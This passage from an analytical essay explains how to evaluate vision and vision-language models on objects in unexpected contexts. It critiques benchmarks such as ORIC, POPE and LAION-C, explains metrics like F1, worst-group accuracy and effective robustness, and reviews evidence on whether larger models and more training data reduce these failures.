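Testers can make as many examples as they want by pasting objects into scenes. Acharya and colleagues made 106,036 pictures this way from COCO. However, a pasted object may differ from its neighbours in ways unrelated to context. The researchers tried to detect the misplaced objects by looking for low confidence in a classifier's output, and this method had an AUC of 0.043. If that figure is right, the classifier was more confident about a misplaced object than about an original one in about 96 per cent of comparisons. Perhaps the pasted objects were fully visible while the original ones were often partly hidden. A reversed sign in the calculation would also produce this figure.

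Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, test vision-language models by asking whether a named object is in an unedited photograph. For their pilot, they took 50 questions from POPE, an older test built on 500 COCO photographs. They changed the object named in each question but kept the photograph and the correct answer. For a photograph of a baseball field, they asked about a vehicle instead of a baseball bat, and both were there. For a rural scene with a cow, they asked about a sheep instead of a truck, and neither was there.

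They then automated the procedure. For questions with the answer "yes", a program ranks the objects in a picture by area and takes candidates from the smaller half. GPT-5 then predicts whether each candidate is present, given the names of the larger objects but not the picture. If it predicts that the candidate is absent, the candidate counts as unexpected and can become a question. For questions with the answer "no", the program finds a similar-looking picture and lists objects that are absent from it. CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image, scores each object, and the program keeps those with the highest scores. The full benchmark has 1,000 photographs and 2,000 questions, half with each answer.

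It is somewhat circular for GPT-5 to take a test whose questions it chose. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined a test made of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Networks less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among better networks, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least eight more points on the filtered test. Selecting questions that one model gets wrong can therefore produce a test that is hard mainly for one generation of models.

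ORIC's filter is milder because it relies on a guess from text, not on a mistake about the picture. Li and colleagues also ran a version with randomly chosen objects. When filtered objects replaced random ones, the share of present objects that each model found fell by 9.6 points for GPT-5, 8.7 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 12.1 for InternVL3 and 18.5 for Emu3. If the filter had selected objects that GPT-5 in particular misses, GPT-5 should have had the largest drop, but the drops for InternVL3 and Emu3 were larger.

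### Choosing the metric

On a test with equally many "yes" and "no" answers, a model that always says "no" is 50 per cent accurate. Li and colleagues use a score that punishes this more heavily. For each answer, precision is the share of the model's uses of it that were right, and recall is the share of questions with that correct answer that the model got right. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

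The overall score is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered "no" every time and scored 33.3, the average of 0 for "yes" and 66.7 for "no".

The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 78.61, and the open-source Qwen3-VL-8B scored highest, at 79.55. Instructing Qwen to reason step by step did not raise its score, but further training on similar questions did.

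A test report should give both the share of present objects a system finds and the share of absent objects it correctly rejects, because a single score can't show which mistakes the system makes. Qwen found 75 per cent of the present objects and rejected 85 per cent of the absent ones. For GPT-5 the figures were 71 and about 87 per cent. (The second is calculated from its overall accuracy, because the published breakdown does not add up.) Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, which draws boxes around objects that the user names, had an overall score of 72.48, but it found 92 per cent of present objects and rejected only 55 per cent of absent ones. A school that bought a gun detector with these rates would miss few guns but get many false alarms.

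An average can also hide failure on a whole kind of picture. Worst-group accuracy, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used to study this problem, is the accuracy on whichever group of pictures the classifier handles worst. The groups usually combine each label with each type of surroundings. Imagine a rifle detector with these results on 1,000 pictures:

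| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no rifle, ordinary clothes | 730 | 723 | 99% |
| rifle, camouflage | 220 | 209 | 95% |
| rifle, ordinary clothes | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| no rifle, camouflage | 10 | 6 | 60% |

The average accuracy is 97.4 per cent, and the worst-group accuracy is 60 per cent. If the detector raised a false alarm for all ten harmless people in camouflage, the average would still be 96.8 per cent.

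Sagawa and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in a real network. They trained a ResNet-50 on 4,795 Waterbirds pictures, only 56 of which showed waterbirds on land. On new pictures, it was 97.3 per cent accurate on average but 60.0 per cent accurate on its worst group. It had made no mistakes on the training pictures, so the problem could be seen only on new ones. These results are old, and methods for fixing the problem have improved on them. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4 per cent accuracy on the worst group and 93.5 per cent on average for a network trained with Sagawa and colleagues' method.

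How the average is calculated also matters. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) explains that the Waterbirds test set contains as many pictures of each bird type on land as on water. Researchers therefore weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. In the rifle example, a plain average of the four groups would be 86 per cent instead of 97.4. Worst-group accuracy, however, covers only the groups that researchers defined. If nobody had made a group for camouflage without a rifle, those ten pictures would have been counted together with the other 730, hiding the classifier's accuracy on them.

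### Setting a baseline

A low score on unusual questions is hard to interpret without the same model's score on ordinary ones. In the ORIC pilot, four models had F1 scores between 96 and 100 on the original questions and about 60 on the replacements. Two of the published F1 scores are higher than the model's accuracy, which is impossible for this metric on a balanced test. The errors are small, however, and all four models were 56 to about 60 per cent accurate on the replacements, which is not far from guessing.

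Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty can't explain the drop because the pictures stayed the same. But a different question directs the model to a different part of the picture, and a vehicle beside a baseball field may be smaller or more hidden than the bat. The sheep question has another complication. A cow looks rather like a sheep, so a model could answer wrongly because of the animal and not the rural scene. The 50 original questions were also unusually easy, since the same models score much lower on POPE as a whole:

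| Model | F1 on POPE | F1 on ORIC |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-9B | 88.7 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0 | 79.6 |
| Emu3-Chat | 86.7 | 64.8 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 86.2 | 67.8 |

For the best models, the gap on the full benchmarks is therefore about 8 to 12 points, not 40. Models within three points of one another on POPE are up to 15 points apart on ORIC, so comparing their POPE scores is almost no help in predicting how they handle unexpected objects.

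Object size could explain part of the gap, because ORIC draws its present objects from the smaller half of the objects in each picture. Small objects make up 45 per cent of ORIC's objects and 28 per cent of POPE's, while large ones make up 14 per cent of ORIC's and 37 per cent of POPE's. Li and colleagues therefore report recall separately for each size. On POPE, GPT-5 found 78 per cent of small objects, 88 per cent of medium ones and 94 per cent of large ones. On ORIC, it found 68, 72 and 84 per cent, respectively.

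Weighted by each benchmark's mix of object sizes, GPT-5's recall is 87.8 per cent on POPE and 71.7 per cent on ORIC. With ORIC's mix, its recall on POPE would be 84.7 per cent, so the difference in mix accounts for about 3 of the 16 points. The same rough calculation for Qwen also gives about 3 points, out of 14. The remaining 13 points for GPT-5 are an upper estimate of the effect of context, because the size classes are broad. "Medium" runs from 24 by 24 to 96 by 96 pixels, a sixteenfold range in area, and ORIC's medium objects may well be towards the lower end.

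To compare classifiers with different ordinary accuracy, a tester needs a more careful baseline. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80 to 75 per cent on an unusual test and another that falls from 90 to 76. The second is more accurate on both tests, yet it loses 14 points and the first only 5. Their measure, effective robustness, is the accuracy on the unusual test beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict:

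$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is model $f$'s accuracy on the ordinary test and $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the unusual one. The function $\beta$ gives the prediction, using a line fitted to the results of many standard models. Before fitting the line, the tester converts each accuracy $x$ to its logit, $\ln x - \ln(1-x)$, as *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes. This stretches the scale near 100 per cent, where each further point is harder to gain.

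Suppose the fitted line is $\text{logit}(\text{acc}_2) = 0.9 \times \text{logit}(\text{acc}_1) - 0.5$, and a new model is 88 per cent accurate on the ordinary test. The logit of 0.88 is 1.99, so the line gives 1.29, which converts back to an expected accuracy of 78.5 per cent on the unusual test. If the model scores 80 per cent on that test, its effective robustness is 1.5 points.

Taori and colleagues fitted their line to the accuracies of 78 standard networks on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a later remake of the ImageNet test set. The line predicted that a large network also trained on 300 million additional images would lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2. It lost 7.5, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that people do equally well on both test sets, so the ideal loss is zero and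 the network had closed only a small part of the gap.

A classifier can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate on the unusual test than an untreated model. On a test with neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points above the line, yet ResNet-50s trained this way were 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary version. The training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that the line predicted even lower accuracy on the test. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the unusual test compared with the untreated model, and a useful remedy should improve both measures. The line is also a poor guide for models trained on much of the web, because they may already have learned from similar unusual scenes.

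### Computing the uncertainty

A test uses a sample of all the questions that the tester could have asked. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent questions, about 95 per cent of such tests will give a result within this margin of $p$:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error is about 14 points for a score of 60 per cent on 50 questions, and about 2 points for 79.5 per cent on 2,000 questions. (F1 is not exactly a proportion, but on ORIC it nearly equals accuracy for the leading models.) The pilot's drop of about 40 points is far too large to be due to chance, but the pilot is too small to determine whether the true score on such questions is 50 or 70.

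The full benchmark also can't show that Qwen3-VL-8B is better than GPT-5, since their scores differ by only 0.9 points. Both models answered the same questions, so a tester can compare them more precisely by counting the questions that only one of them got right. If that happened on 15 per cent of the 2,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be 1.7 points, which is still larger than the gap. Li and colleagues asked each question in four wordings, but this does not make 8,000 independent questions. Models may also tend to get questions about the same photograph right or wrong together, which would widen the true margin.

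The formula is unreliable for small groups, such as the ten people in camouflage above. For six right out of ten, an exact method called the Clopper-Pearson interval, which Taori and colleagues use for their results, gives a range of 26 to 88 per cent for the true accuracy. Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because the lowest of several noisy results is often low by chance. If a classifier were truly 80 per cent accurate on four groups of 50 pictures each, its measured worst-group accuracy would average about 74 per cent. To measure an accuracy of 80 per cent to within 3 points, a tester needs roughly 680 pictures from that group, and halving the margin takes four times as many.

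These margins reflect only the uncertainty from which questions were chosen. The seed experiments showed that a second network from the same training process may give different answers. A developer who wants to judge a training method rather than one network should therefore test several networks.

### Signs of a bad test

Wrong labels are easy to overlook because testers naturally blame the model for a mismatch. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel all 500 POPE photographs. Of the recorded "yes" answers, 9.3 per cent were wrong and another 13.8 per cent were ambiguous. The original annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. A perfect model would therefore have lost about 9 points of recall, even without counting the ambiguous cases. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth of 17 models, and Ovis2-4B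 rose from third to first.

Label errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes. For instance, PaliGemma answered "yes" to only 137 of 4,500 POPE questions about supposedly absent objects. *DASH* (2025) reports many faulty labels among those 137 and therefore considers the test saturated.

ORIC uses the same COCO labels as POPE, and its method could make labelling errors more common. Neuhaus and Hein found that 1.6 per cent of POPE's "no" labels were wrong or ambiguous when the absent objects were chosen at random, but 9.5 per cent when they were ones that often accompany the visible objects. Objects that are likely to be in a scene are sometimes present but unlabelled. From the objects missing from a picture's labels, ORIC selects those that CLIP scores as the best match, so it could pick objects that are actually present.

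Li and colleagues checked 300 ORIC questions and found six wrong labels, though they judged the context only borderline unusual in another 125. They also had people answer 200 questions again. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.6 when graded against those new answers, about the same as on the full benchmark, so faulty labels probably do not explain most of ORIC's difficulty.

A test may also include objects that people can't see. Neuhaus and Hein mention people behind glass and a thin stripe of carrot in a coleslaw. On ORIC, 45 per cent of the objects cover less area than 24 by 24 pixels. Missing such a small object is a different failure from missing a train in an office. Researchers can fix this by showing people the same pictures at the resolution the model receives and dropping the questions those people can't answer.

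Testing a vision-language model with only one wording of each question is another warning sign. "Is there a train in the image?" and "Have you noticed a train in the image?" ask for the same fact, but the second slightly presupposes that the train is there, which may affect the model's answer. Li and colleagues averaged over four wordings and separately examined questions that a model got wrong in all four. They classified 50 of these failures for each of the three best models. The most common cause was an expectation raised by the scene as a whole (23 to 25 cases per model), followed by an expectation raised by particular objects that usually appear together (14 to 19).

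## Testing whether larger models and more data reduce the failures

A new version of a classifier usually has more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more training data and a newer design. If it makes fewer out-of-context errors than the old version, any of these changes could be the reason. Someone deciding whether to wait for a larger version needs to know how much of the improvement comes from size.

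### How to run the test

The best method is to change one factor at a time. To measure the effect of size, a developer trains a small and a large network on the same pictures for the same number of steps. To measure the effect of data, the developer trains the same network design on datasets of different sizes. Training these models is expensive, so many researchers compare existing ones, among which larger models tend to have been trained on more data. Among the 36 vision models in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), the correlation between model size and dataset size was 0.59. A chart of errors against model size therefore partly reflects the effect of data. Comparing pairs of models that differ only in size reduces this problem.

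The next step is to plot each model's accuracy on the unusual test against its accuracy on the ordinary one. Miller and colleagues (2021) found that the points for many models lie close to a straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) reports that the slope and height of the line depend on the two tests, and that models well above it are very rare.

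A model can make fewer out-of-context errors without rising above the line. In the earlier example of effective robustness, a model on the line with 88 per cent ordinary accuracy has 78.5 per cent accuracy on the unusual test, and one with 98 per cent ordinary accuracy has 95.3 per cent. The error rate on the unusual test falls from 21.5 to 4.7 per cent, although both models have zero effective robustness. A buyer would welcome that improvement, but a researcher would be more interested in a model above the line, because something other than general accuracy must have helped it.

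The line usually holds, but not always. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues trained networks on small pictures and found that the relationship broke down when they pixelated the pictures or added noise. With one method of pruning, which removes some of a network's weights, networks with higher ordinary accuracy could even do worse on noisy pictures. None of the properties they measured, including ordinary accuracy, consistently explained which models did well.

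Testers also have to check whether the training data already contains pictures like those in the test. Such overlap, called test contamination, affects ImageNet-C, a popular set of ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise, weather effects or compression. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found pictures with similar flaws in LAION, a web collection that developers use to train vision models. A model trained on LAION may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because it was trained on similar pictures rather than because it can handle unfamiliar ones.

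To measure how much training on distortions can help, they also trained a large network further on 336,000 pictures with the six new distortions they had invented for their test. Its average accuracy on those distortions rose from 57 to 88 per cent, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures fell from 99.8 to 99.2 per cent. The network stayed the same size, so a comparison that ignored the training data could have attributed the 31-point gain to something else.

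Training a detector on the kinds of settings used to test it can still help users. If a vendor's data covers people in costume, the detector may work better on them. But a high score in settings the data covers is weak evidence of how well the detector works in settings the data leaves out.

### From ImageNet to CLIP

*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) is an early study that varied model size, dataset size and training length separately. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 and a deeper network three times as wide on sets of about 1 million to 13 million pictures, combining every dataset size with every training length, from 112,000 to 1.12 million steps. They then adapted each network to ImageNet and tested it on unusual pictures, including those in ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles.

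Training the larger network on the largest dataset for the longest time, rather than on the smallest dataset for the shortest time, removed 20 to 30 per cent of its errors on most of the unusual tests. An error rate of 40 per cent, for instance, would fall to between 28 and 32 per cent. This took ten times as many training steps and so about ten times the compute. Replacing the smaller network with the larger one removed 5 to 20 per cent of the errors. Longer training alone was less useful. With fewer than the full 13 million pictures, the network was less accurate after 1.12 million steps than after 457,000, probably because it had begun to memorise the pictures.

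Djolonga and colleagues also pasted 614 objects onto 867 nature photographs and varied each object's position, size and rotation. With more training data, accuracy became more even across positions, sizes and angles, and the effect was stronger in the larger network. More data could therefore help a network recognize a clarinet held at an odd angle. The result doesn't show that the networks depended less on the background, because the researchers compared each network's accuracy at one angle or position with its own accuracy at others.

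In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP can classify pictures zero-shot, meaning without training on the task. A user writes a description of each label, such as "a photo of a cow", and the model picks the one that fits the picture best. CLIP did much better on unusual versions of ImageNet than expected from its accuracy on the ordinary version. Its developers credited the training on language, but the training data was also far larger and more varied than ImageNet.

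Fang and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP is robust because it learns from captions or because its training pictures are diverse. They trained a CLIP-style network on ImageNet alone, with captions made from the labels, and it was no more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same pictures. Because learning from captions did not improve robustness by itself, they concluded that the diversity of the training pictures was the main cause.

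If the pictures matter most, a well-chosen small set might replace a huge one. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, assembled up to 2.4 million pictures of 100 ImageNet classes from several sources and trained ordinary ResNet-50s on them. They tested the networks on ImageNetV2, sketches, artistic renditions and photographs that had misled earlier networks. The table gives the average accuracy on these four tests for their networks and for ResNet-50s trained on standard collections.

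| Training pictures | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on unusual tests |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 from ImageNet's 100 classes | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| about 240,000, with a second source | 90.4% | 51.1% |
| about 1.2 million from mixed sources | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| about 2.4 million from mixed sources | 92.7% | 70.2% |
| about 1.2 million, all of ImageNet | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| about 12 million, ImageNet and a larger version of it | 93.9% | 53.8% |

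Errors on the unusual tests fell from 57.6 to 29.8 per cent with twenty times as many training pictures. Feuer and colleagues describe the network trained on 2.4 million pictures as comparable in accuracy and robustness to a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. The network trained on 1.2 million mixed pictures scored 15 points higher on the unusual tests than the one trained on all of ImageNet, but nearly 5 points lower on ordinary pictures.

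Even so, 2.4 million pictures are not a general substitute for CLIP's 400 million. The smaller set covers only 100 classes, with about 24,000 pictures each, whereas CLIP can attempt almost any label. The mixed set may also contain more sketches and odd photographs like those in the tests. But a gun detector needs few labels, so its vendor could try the same approach and collect varied pictures of instruments, tools and costumes before paying for a much larger model.

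Design and size mattered as well as data. Among models trained on ImageNet alone, VGG-16, from 2014, averaged 26.6 per cent on the unusual tests when choosing among all 1,000 classes, while VOLO-D5, from 2021, averaged 59.4 per cent. Greater size helped, but a larger network could be less robust when Feuer and colleagues trained it on 120,000 pictures or fewer. They also surveyed 650 published models. The 100 most robust included 63 per cent of the models with over 100 million parameters and 3 per cent of those with fewer than 50 million, though the larger models often had other advantages.

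The effects of model size and training data on text classifiers can vary by task, so one test on unfamiliar text is not enough. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared five sizes of the language model BERT, and versions of the related model RoBERTa trained on 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Among models with equal accuracy on familiar text, larger ones were more accurate on average on unfamiliar text when the task was to label reviews as positive or negative. Size made little difference when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, or to find an answer in a passage. More training text helped with reviews and sentence pairs but not with finding answers.

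When Liu and colleagues trained on single-sentence reviews and tested on whole paragraphs, the larger models had lower effective robustness, a reversal hidden by the averages. They were more accurate than the smaller models on single sentences but no better on longer texts. These models are old and small by current standards, but in a much newer study of images, the effect of model size also depended on the test.

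### One shortcut and two

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) ran three zero-shot tests on each of 194 public CLIP-type models. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, and their training sets ranged from 13 million to 12.8 billion images.

The first was ImageNet. In the second, CelebA, the classifier must tell whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair, and the possible shortcut is the person's sex. Blond men are rare in the data and are usually the worst group. In the third, UrbanCars, the classifier must tell whether a car is a city type, such as a compact, or a country type, such as a pickup. Each image shows a car pasted onto a city or country background with another object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The background and the object are both possible shortcuts, which makes eight groups,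 including country cars on a city street beside a traffic light.

To relate size to performance, Sarridis and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. It compares the order of the models by size with their order by score:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If five models have size ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and score ranks 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0. For CelebA and UrbanCars, the score is worst-group accuracy.

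| Property of the model | ImageNet | CelebA (one shortcut) | UrbanCars (two shortcuts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pictures | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per picture | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models were clearly better on ImageNet, and less clearly so on CelebA. On UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and score was 0.05. This is compatible with no relation, because with 194 models, chance alone can produce a correlation of up to about 0.14 in either direction. The result depends partly on how the researchers described the labels. With a different set of 80 descriptions, the UrbanCars score had a correlation of 0.19 with model size, which is weak but probably not zero, and 0.49 with data size.

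Larger models in the collection may differ from smaller ones in ways besides size, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. They found 11 groups of these, which gave 26 pairs. On ImageNet, the larger model was better in 25 of the 26 pairs, by 2.6 points on average. On CelebA, it was worse in 16 pairs, and the average change was −0.6 points. On UrbanCars, it was better in 12 pairs, worse in 13 and equal in one, and the average change was −4.2 points.

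The figure of −4.2 is weak evidence that size does harm. The 26 pairs are not independent, since a group of four models supplies six of them and one poor model can affect three. The fall also comes from two related Google families, SigLIP and SigLIP2. In their nine pairs, the larger model was on average 15 points worse, while in the other 17 pairs it was about 1.5 points better. In one SigLIP2 group, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4 to 34.4 to 50.4 per cent as the models grew.

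Such large swings are unlikely to be sampling error. Nearly all the published UrbanCars scores are multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests 250 pictures per group and a margin of error of about 6 points on a single score. Some swings may come from the labels. A model that applies the word "pickup" too broadly will misclassify city cars on any background, which lowers its worst-group accuracy even if the background has no effect on its predictions.

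Another of the study's results does suggest that the surroundings influence the larger models' answers. The correlation between model size and accuracy was highest, at 0.52, when both the background and the extra object matched the car. It was 0.49 when only the background conflicted with the car, 0.25 when only the object did, and 0.16 when both did. A general preference for one label can't easily explain this pattern, because it would affect matching and conflicting pictures alike. The correlation between data size and accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.61 in all four cases.

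The evidence on data quality is less clear than the study's summary suggests. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection of about 2 billion pictures, averaged 78.7 per cent on the worst UrbanCars group, while models trained on an unfiltered collection of 2.5 billion averaged 54.1. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this 25-point gap to filtering alone, but DFNDR-2B comes from the researchers who built the MobileCLIP2 models, so the design of those models may account for part of it. Models trained on two other filtered collections of similar size averaged 62.8 and 49.7 per cent.

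A more direct comparison is between CommonPool-1B, an unfiltered collection, and DataComp-1B, which researchers filtered from the same source. Models trained on the filtered version were 23 points better on ImageNet and 28 points better on CelebA's worst group. On UrbanCars, both sets of models averaged 62.0 per cent. These averages also mix different models, but they provide no evidence that ordinary filtering removes a double shortcut. Researchers who filter a collection decide what counts as a good picture, and may discard the unusual scenes a classifier most needs.

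Extra compute can also be used to process images in finer detail. Most of these models divide an image into square patches and process each as a unit, so halving the patch width quadruples the number of patches. In seven matched comparisons, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was on average 6.8 points higher with patches 16 pixels wide than with patches 32 pixels wide, and the finer patches did better in six of the seven. On CelebA, the coarser patches did better by 1.6 points. Perhaps fine detail matters more for recognizing a car in a busy scene than for recognizing hair that fills much of the image.

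People choosing a model can't rely on ImageNet accuracy to avoid out-of-context failures. One SigLIP model and one CLIP model had almost identical ImageNet accuracy, at 83.1 and 83.0 per cent, but on the worst UrbanCars group the SigLIP model scored 86.4 per cent and the CLIP model 31.2 per cent.

The study has limits that matter for a security system. None of its models has more than 3.6 billion parameters. All of them worked zero-shot, whereas a vendor would normally train a detector on its own pictures, which might strengthen or weaken a shortcut. The UrbanCars pictures are composites, so a model may respond to an unnatural edge or scale as well as to the setting. CelebA shows faces and UrbanCars shows pasted cars, so the datasets differ in much more than the number of shortcuts. The results show that increasing model size is an unreliable remedy on UrbanCars, but not that adding a second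 shortcut makes it unreliable.

### Distorted objects in ordinary settings

LAION-C, the test with six invented distortions, gives a more favourable result. Li, Klein and colleagues wanted pictures that even a web-scale training set would not contain. They rebuilt photographs as mosaics of other photographs, redrew them in short vertical lines, shifted strips sideways, covered them with geometric shapes or small stickers, or altered the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five strengths. By a standard statistical measure of the difference between image collections, LAION-C is further from LAION (about 70) than ImageNet-C is (about 40).

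The study tested 58 vision models, two general-purpose models and 19 people, who had to choose among 16 categories such as "dog" and "chair". People saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to answer. For each distortion, the table shows the best human score and the best score among models with published totals, both averaged over all five strengths.

| Distortion | Best person | Best model |
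|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Shifted strips | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Brightness checkerboard | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best single model, from the EVA family, averaged 67.5 per cent over all six distortions. The best human scores average 55.2 per cent and the typical ones 47.0. A ResNet-50 averaged 19.9 per cent, so newer models do much better on distortions that they had probably never seen. Size seems to have helped, since BEiT-v2 models with the same training data and patch size averaged 42.2 per cent in the base version and 47.7 in the large one.

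Whether people or models do better depends on the conditions. Zimmerli and colleagues covered pictures with a semi-transparent geometric pattern and gave six people unlimited time to choose among ten classes. The people's accuracy stayed above 93 per cent however strong the pattern was, while the best of five models reached about 87 per cent at the highest strength. LAION-C therefore shows that strong models can match people who get only a glance at a badly damaged picture.

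The result also can't be applied to out-of-context pictures, because a distortion damages the object but usually leaves it in its normal setting, which is still good evidence of what the object is. In an underwater photograph of a fish almost entirely hidden by stickers, the water might favour "fish" by 50:1 and the few visible scales by 2:1, for combined odds of 100:1. If the same fish lies on an office desk, the scene might give odds of 1:500, and the same scales would raise them only to 1:250. A model that relies heavily on the surroundings would do well on the first picture and badly on the second.

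Li, Klein and colleagues think that models use the background to identify objects covered by stickers in LAION-C. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92 per cent of the object, yet some models still answer correctly. Relying on context can therefore raise a model's score on LAION-C and lower it on UrbanCars. A vendor's result on distorted pictures does not show that its detector can handle an object in an unusual context, such as a clarinet held by a person in camouflage.

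The models' mistakes also differed from people's. The researchers measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two observers fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Between people and models, it ranged from about 0 to 0.45. If a person and a model were each right on 55 per cent of the pictures, they would both be right or both be wrong on about half of them by chance. With a kappa of 0.4, that share would rise only to about 70 per cent. A user who expects a model to misclassify the pictures that look difficult to a person will therefore often be wrong.

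### A straight line that cannot reach zero

Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their 36 models, the largest of which has 2.9 billion parameters. They changed ImageNet pictures in several ways and counted how often a model that had classified the original correctly then got the changed version wrong. If $x$ is the number of parameters, their line for this error rate, in per cent, is

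$$E = 141.18 - 13.39\log_{10}x$$

Every tenfold increase in size thus goes with a fall of 13.4 points. The study's title refers to adversarial robustness, but the researchers did not search for the change that would most mislead each model. They changed colours at random, used fixed recipes for the masks, artificial backgrounds and corruptions, and included one category of existing drawings and other artistic versions of the objects. The line therefore describes errors on altered pictures, not resistance to an attacker who can adapt to the model. The researchers leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

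Extending the line to larger models would also be a mistake, because it reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters and gives an impossible −6 per cent at 100 billion. The true curve must flatten before then, but the data are not enough to tell where. One alternative is a curve on which each tenfold increase in size removes the same share of the errors instead of the same number of percentage points. The curve in the table is matched to the line at 100 million and 1 billion parameters, so each tenfold increase removes 39 per cent of the errors.

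| Parameters | Straight line | Curve with a constant share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| 1 billion | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| 10 billion | 7.3% | 12.5% |
| 35 billion | 0% | 9.6% |
| 100 billion | −6.1% | 7.6% |

The two curves never differ by more than about 5 points over the sizes that Zimmerli and colleagues tested. Individual models scatter around the fit, so it would be hard to choose between the curves. Yet at 35 billion parameters, one predicts no errors and the other predicts an error rate of nearly one in ten. The errors could also level off at a fixed rate because some altered pictures no longer contain enough evidence to classify them.

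When Zimmerli and colleagues included both model size and amount of data in one formula, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a fall of 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in data with a fall of only 0.5. This looks like the reverse of what Sarridis and colleagues found. Part of the explanation may be DINOv2, a family of models that had among the lowest error rates after training on only 142 million carefully selected pictures, which makes the number of pictures look less important. The tests also differ, because most of Zimmerli and colleagues' alterations damage the picture or change its style, and none puts an object in a setting that favours a particular wrong label.

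They came closest to testing context by cutting out objects and placing them on black or patterned backgrounds. Among CLIP models of the same size, one trained on 400 million pictures misclassified 20.5 per cent of the objects on black that it had recognised in the original photographs. One trained on 2.5 billion pictures from the same source, selected by the same method, misclassified 19.0 per cent, and one trained on a different collection of 2 billion misclassified 16.4 per cent. Six times as much data reduced the error rate by 1.5 points, less than the 2.6-point difference between the two larger collections, which were similar in size. But a black background only removes helpful context, and a model that copes with this may still fail when the background is misleading.

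### Larger and newer models

The studies by Sarridis and by Zimmerli cover models only up to a few billion parameters. LAION-C includes two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which averaged 54.1 and 50.2 per cent, below the best specialised vision models. However, these two models are now old, and the test measured performance on distorted images rather than on objects out of context.

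On ORIC's questions about unexpected objects, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 did about as well as Qwen3-VL-8B, which has only about 8 billion parameters. The two models also differ in data and training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. GPT-5's score also doesn't show how well the frontier models of 2026 would do, because they may have learned from different pictures and may process them in more detail.

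A tester could measure progress since then by giving ORIC's questions to several sizes of a current model from one developer, with ordinary questions about the same photographs as a baseline. New photographs would be better, because the 2025 questions are public and may have entered the training data. A vendor could similarly compare two versions of its detector on pictures of harmless objects from the buildings where it will be used.

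## Testing whether compute buys resistance to adversarial inputs

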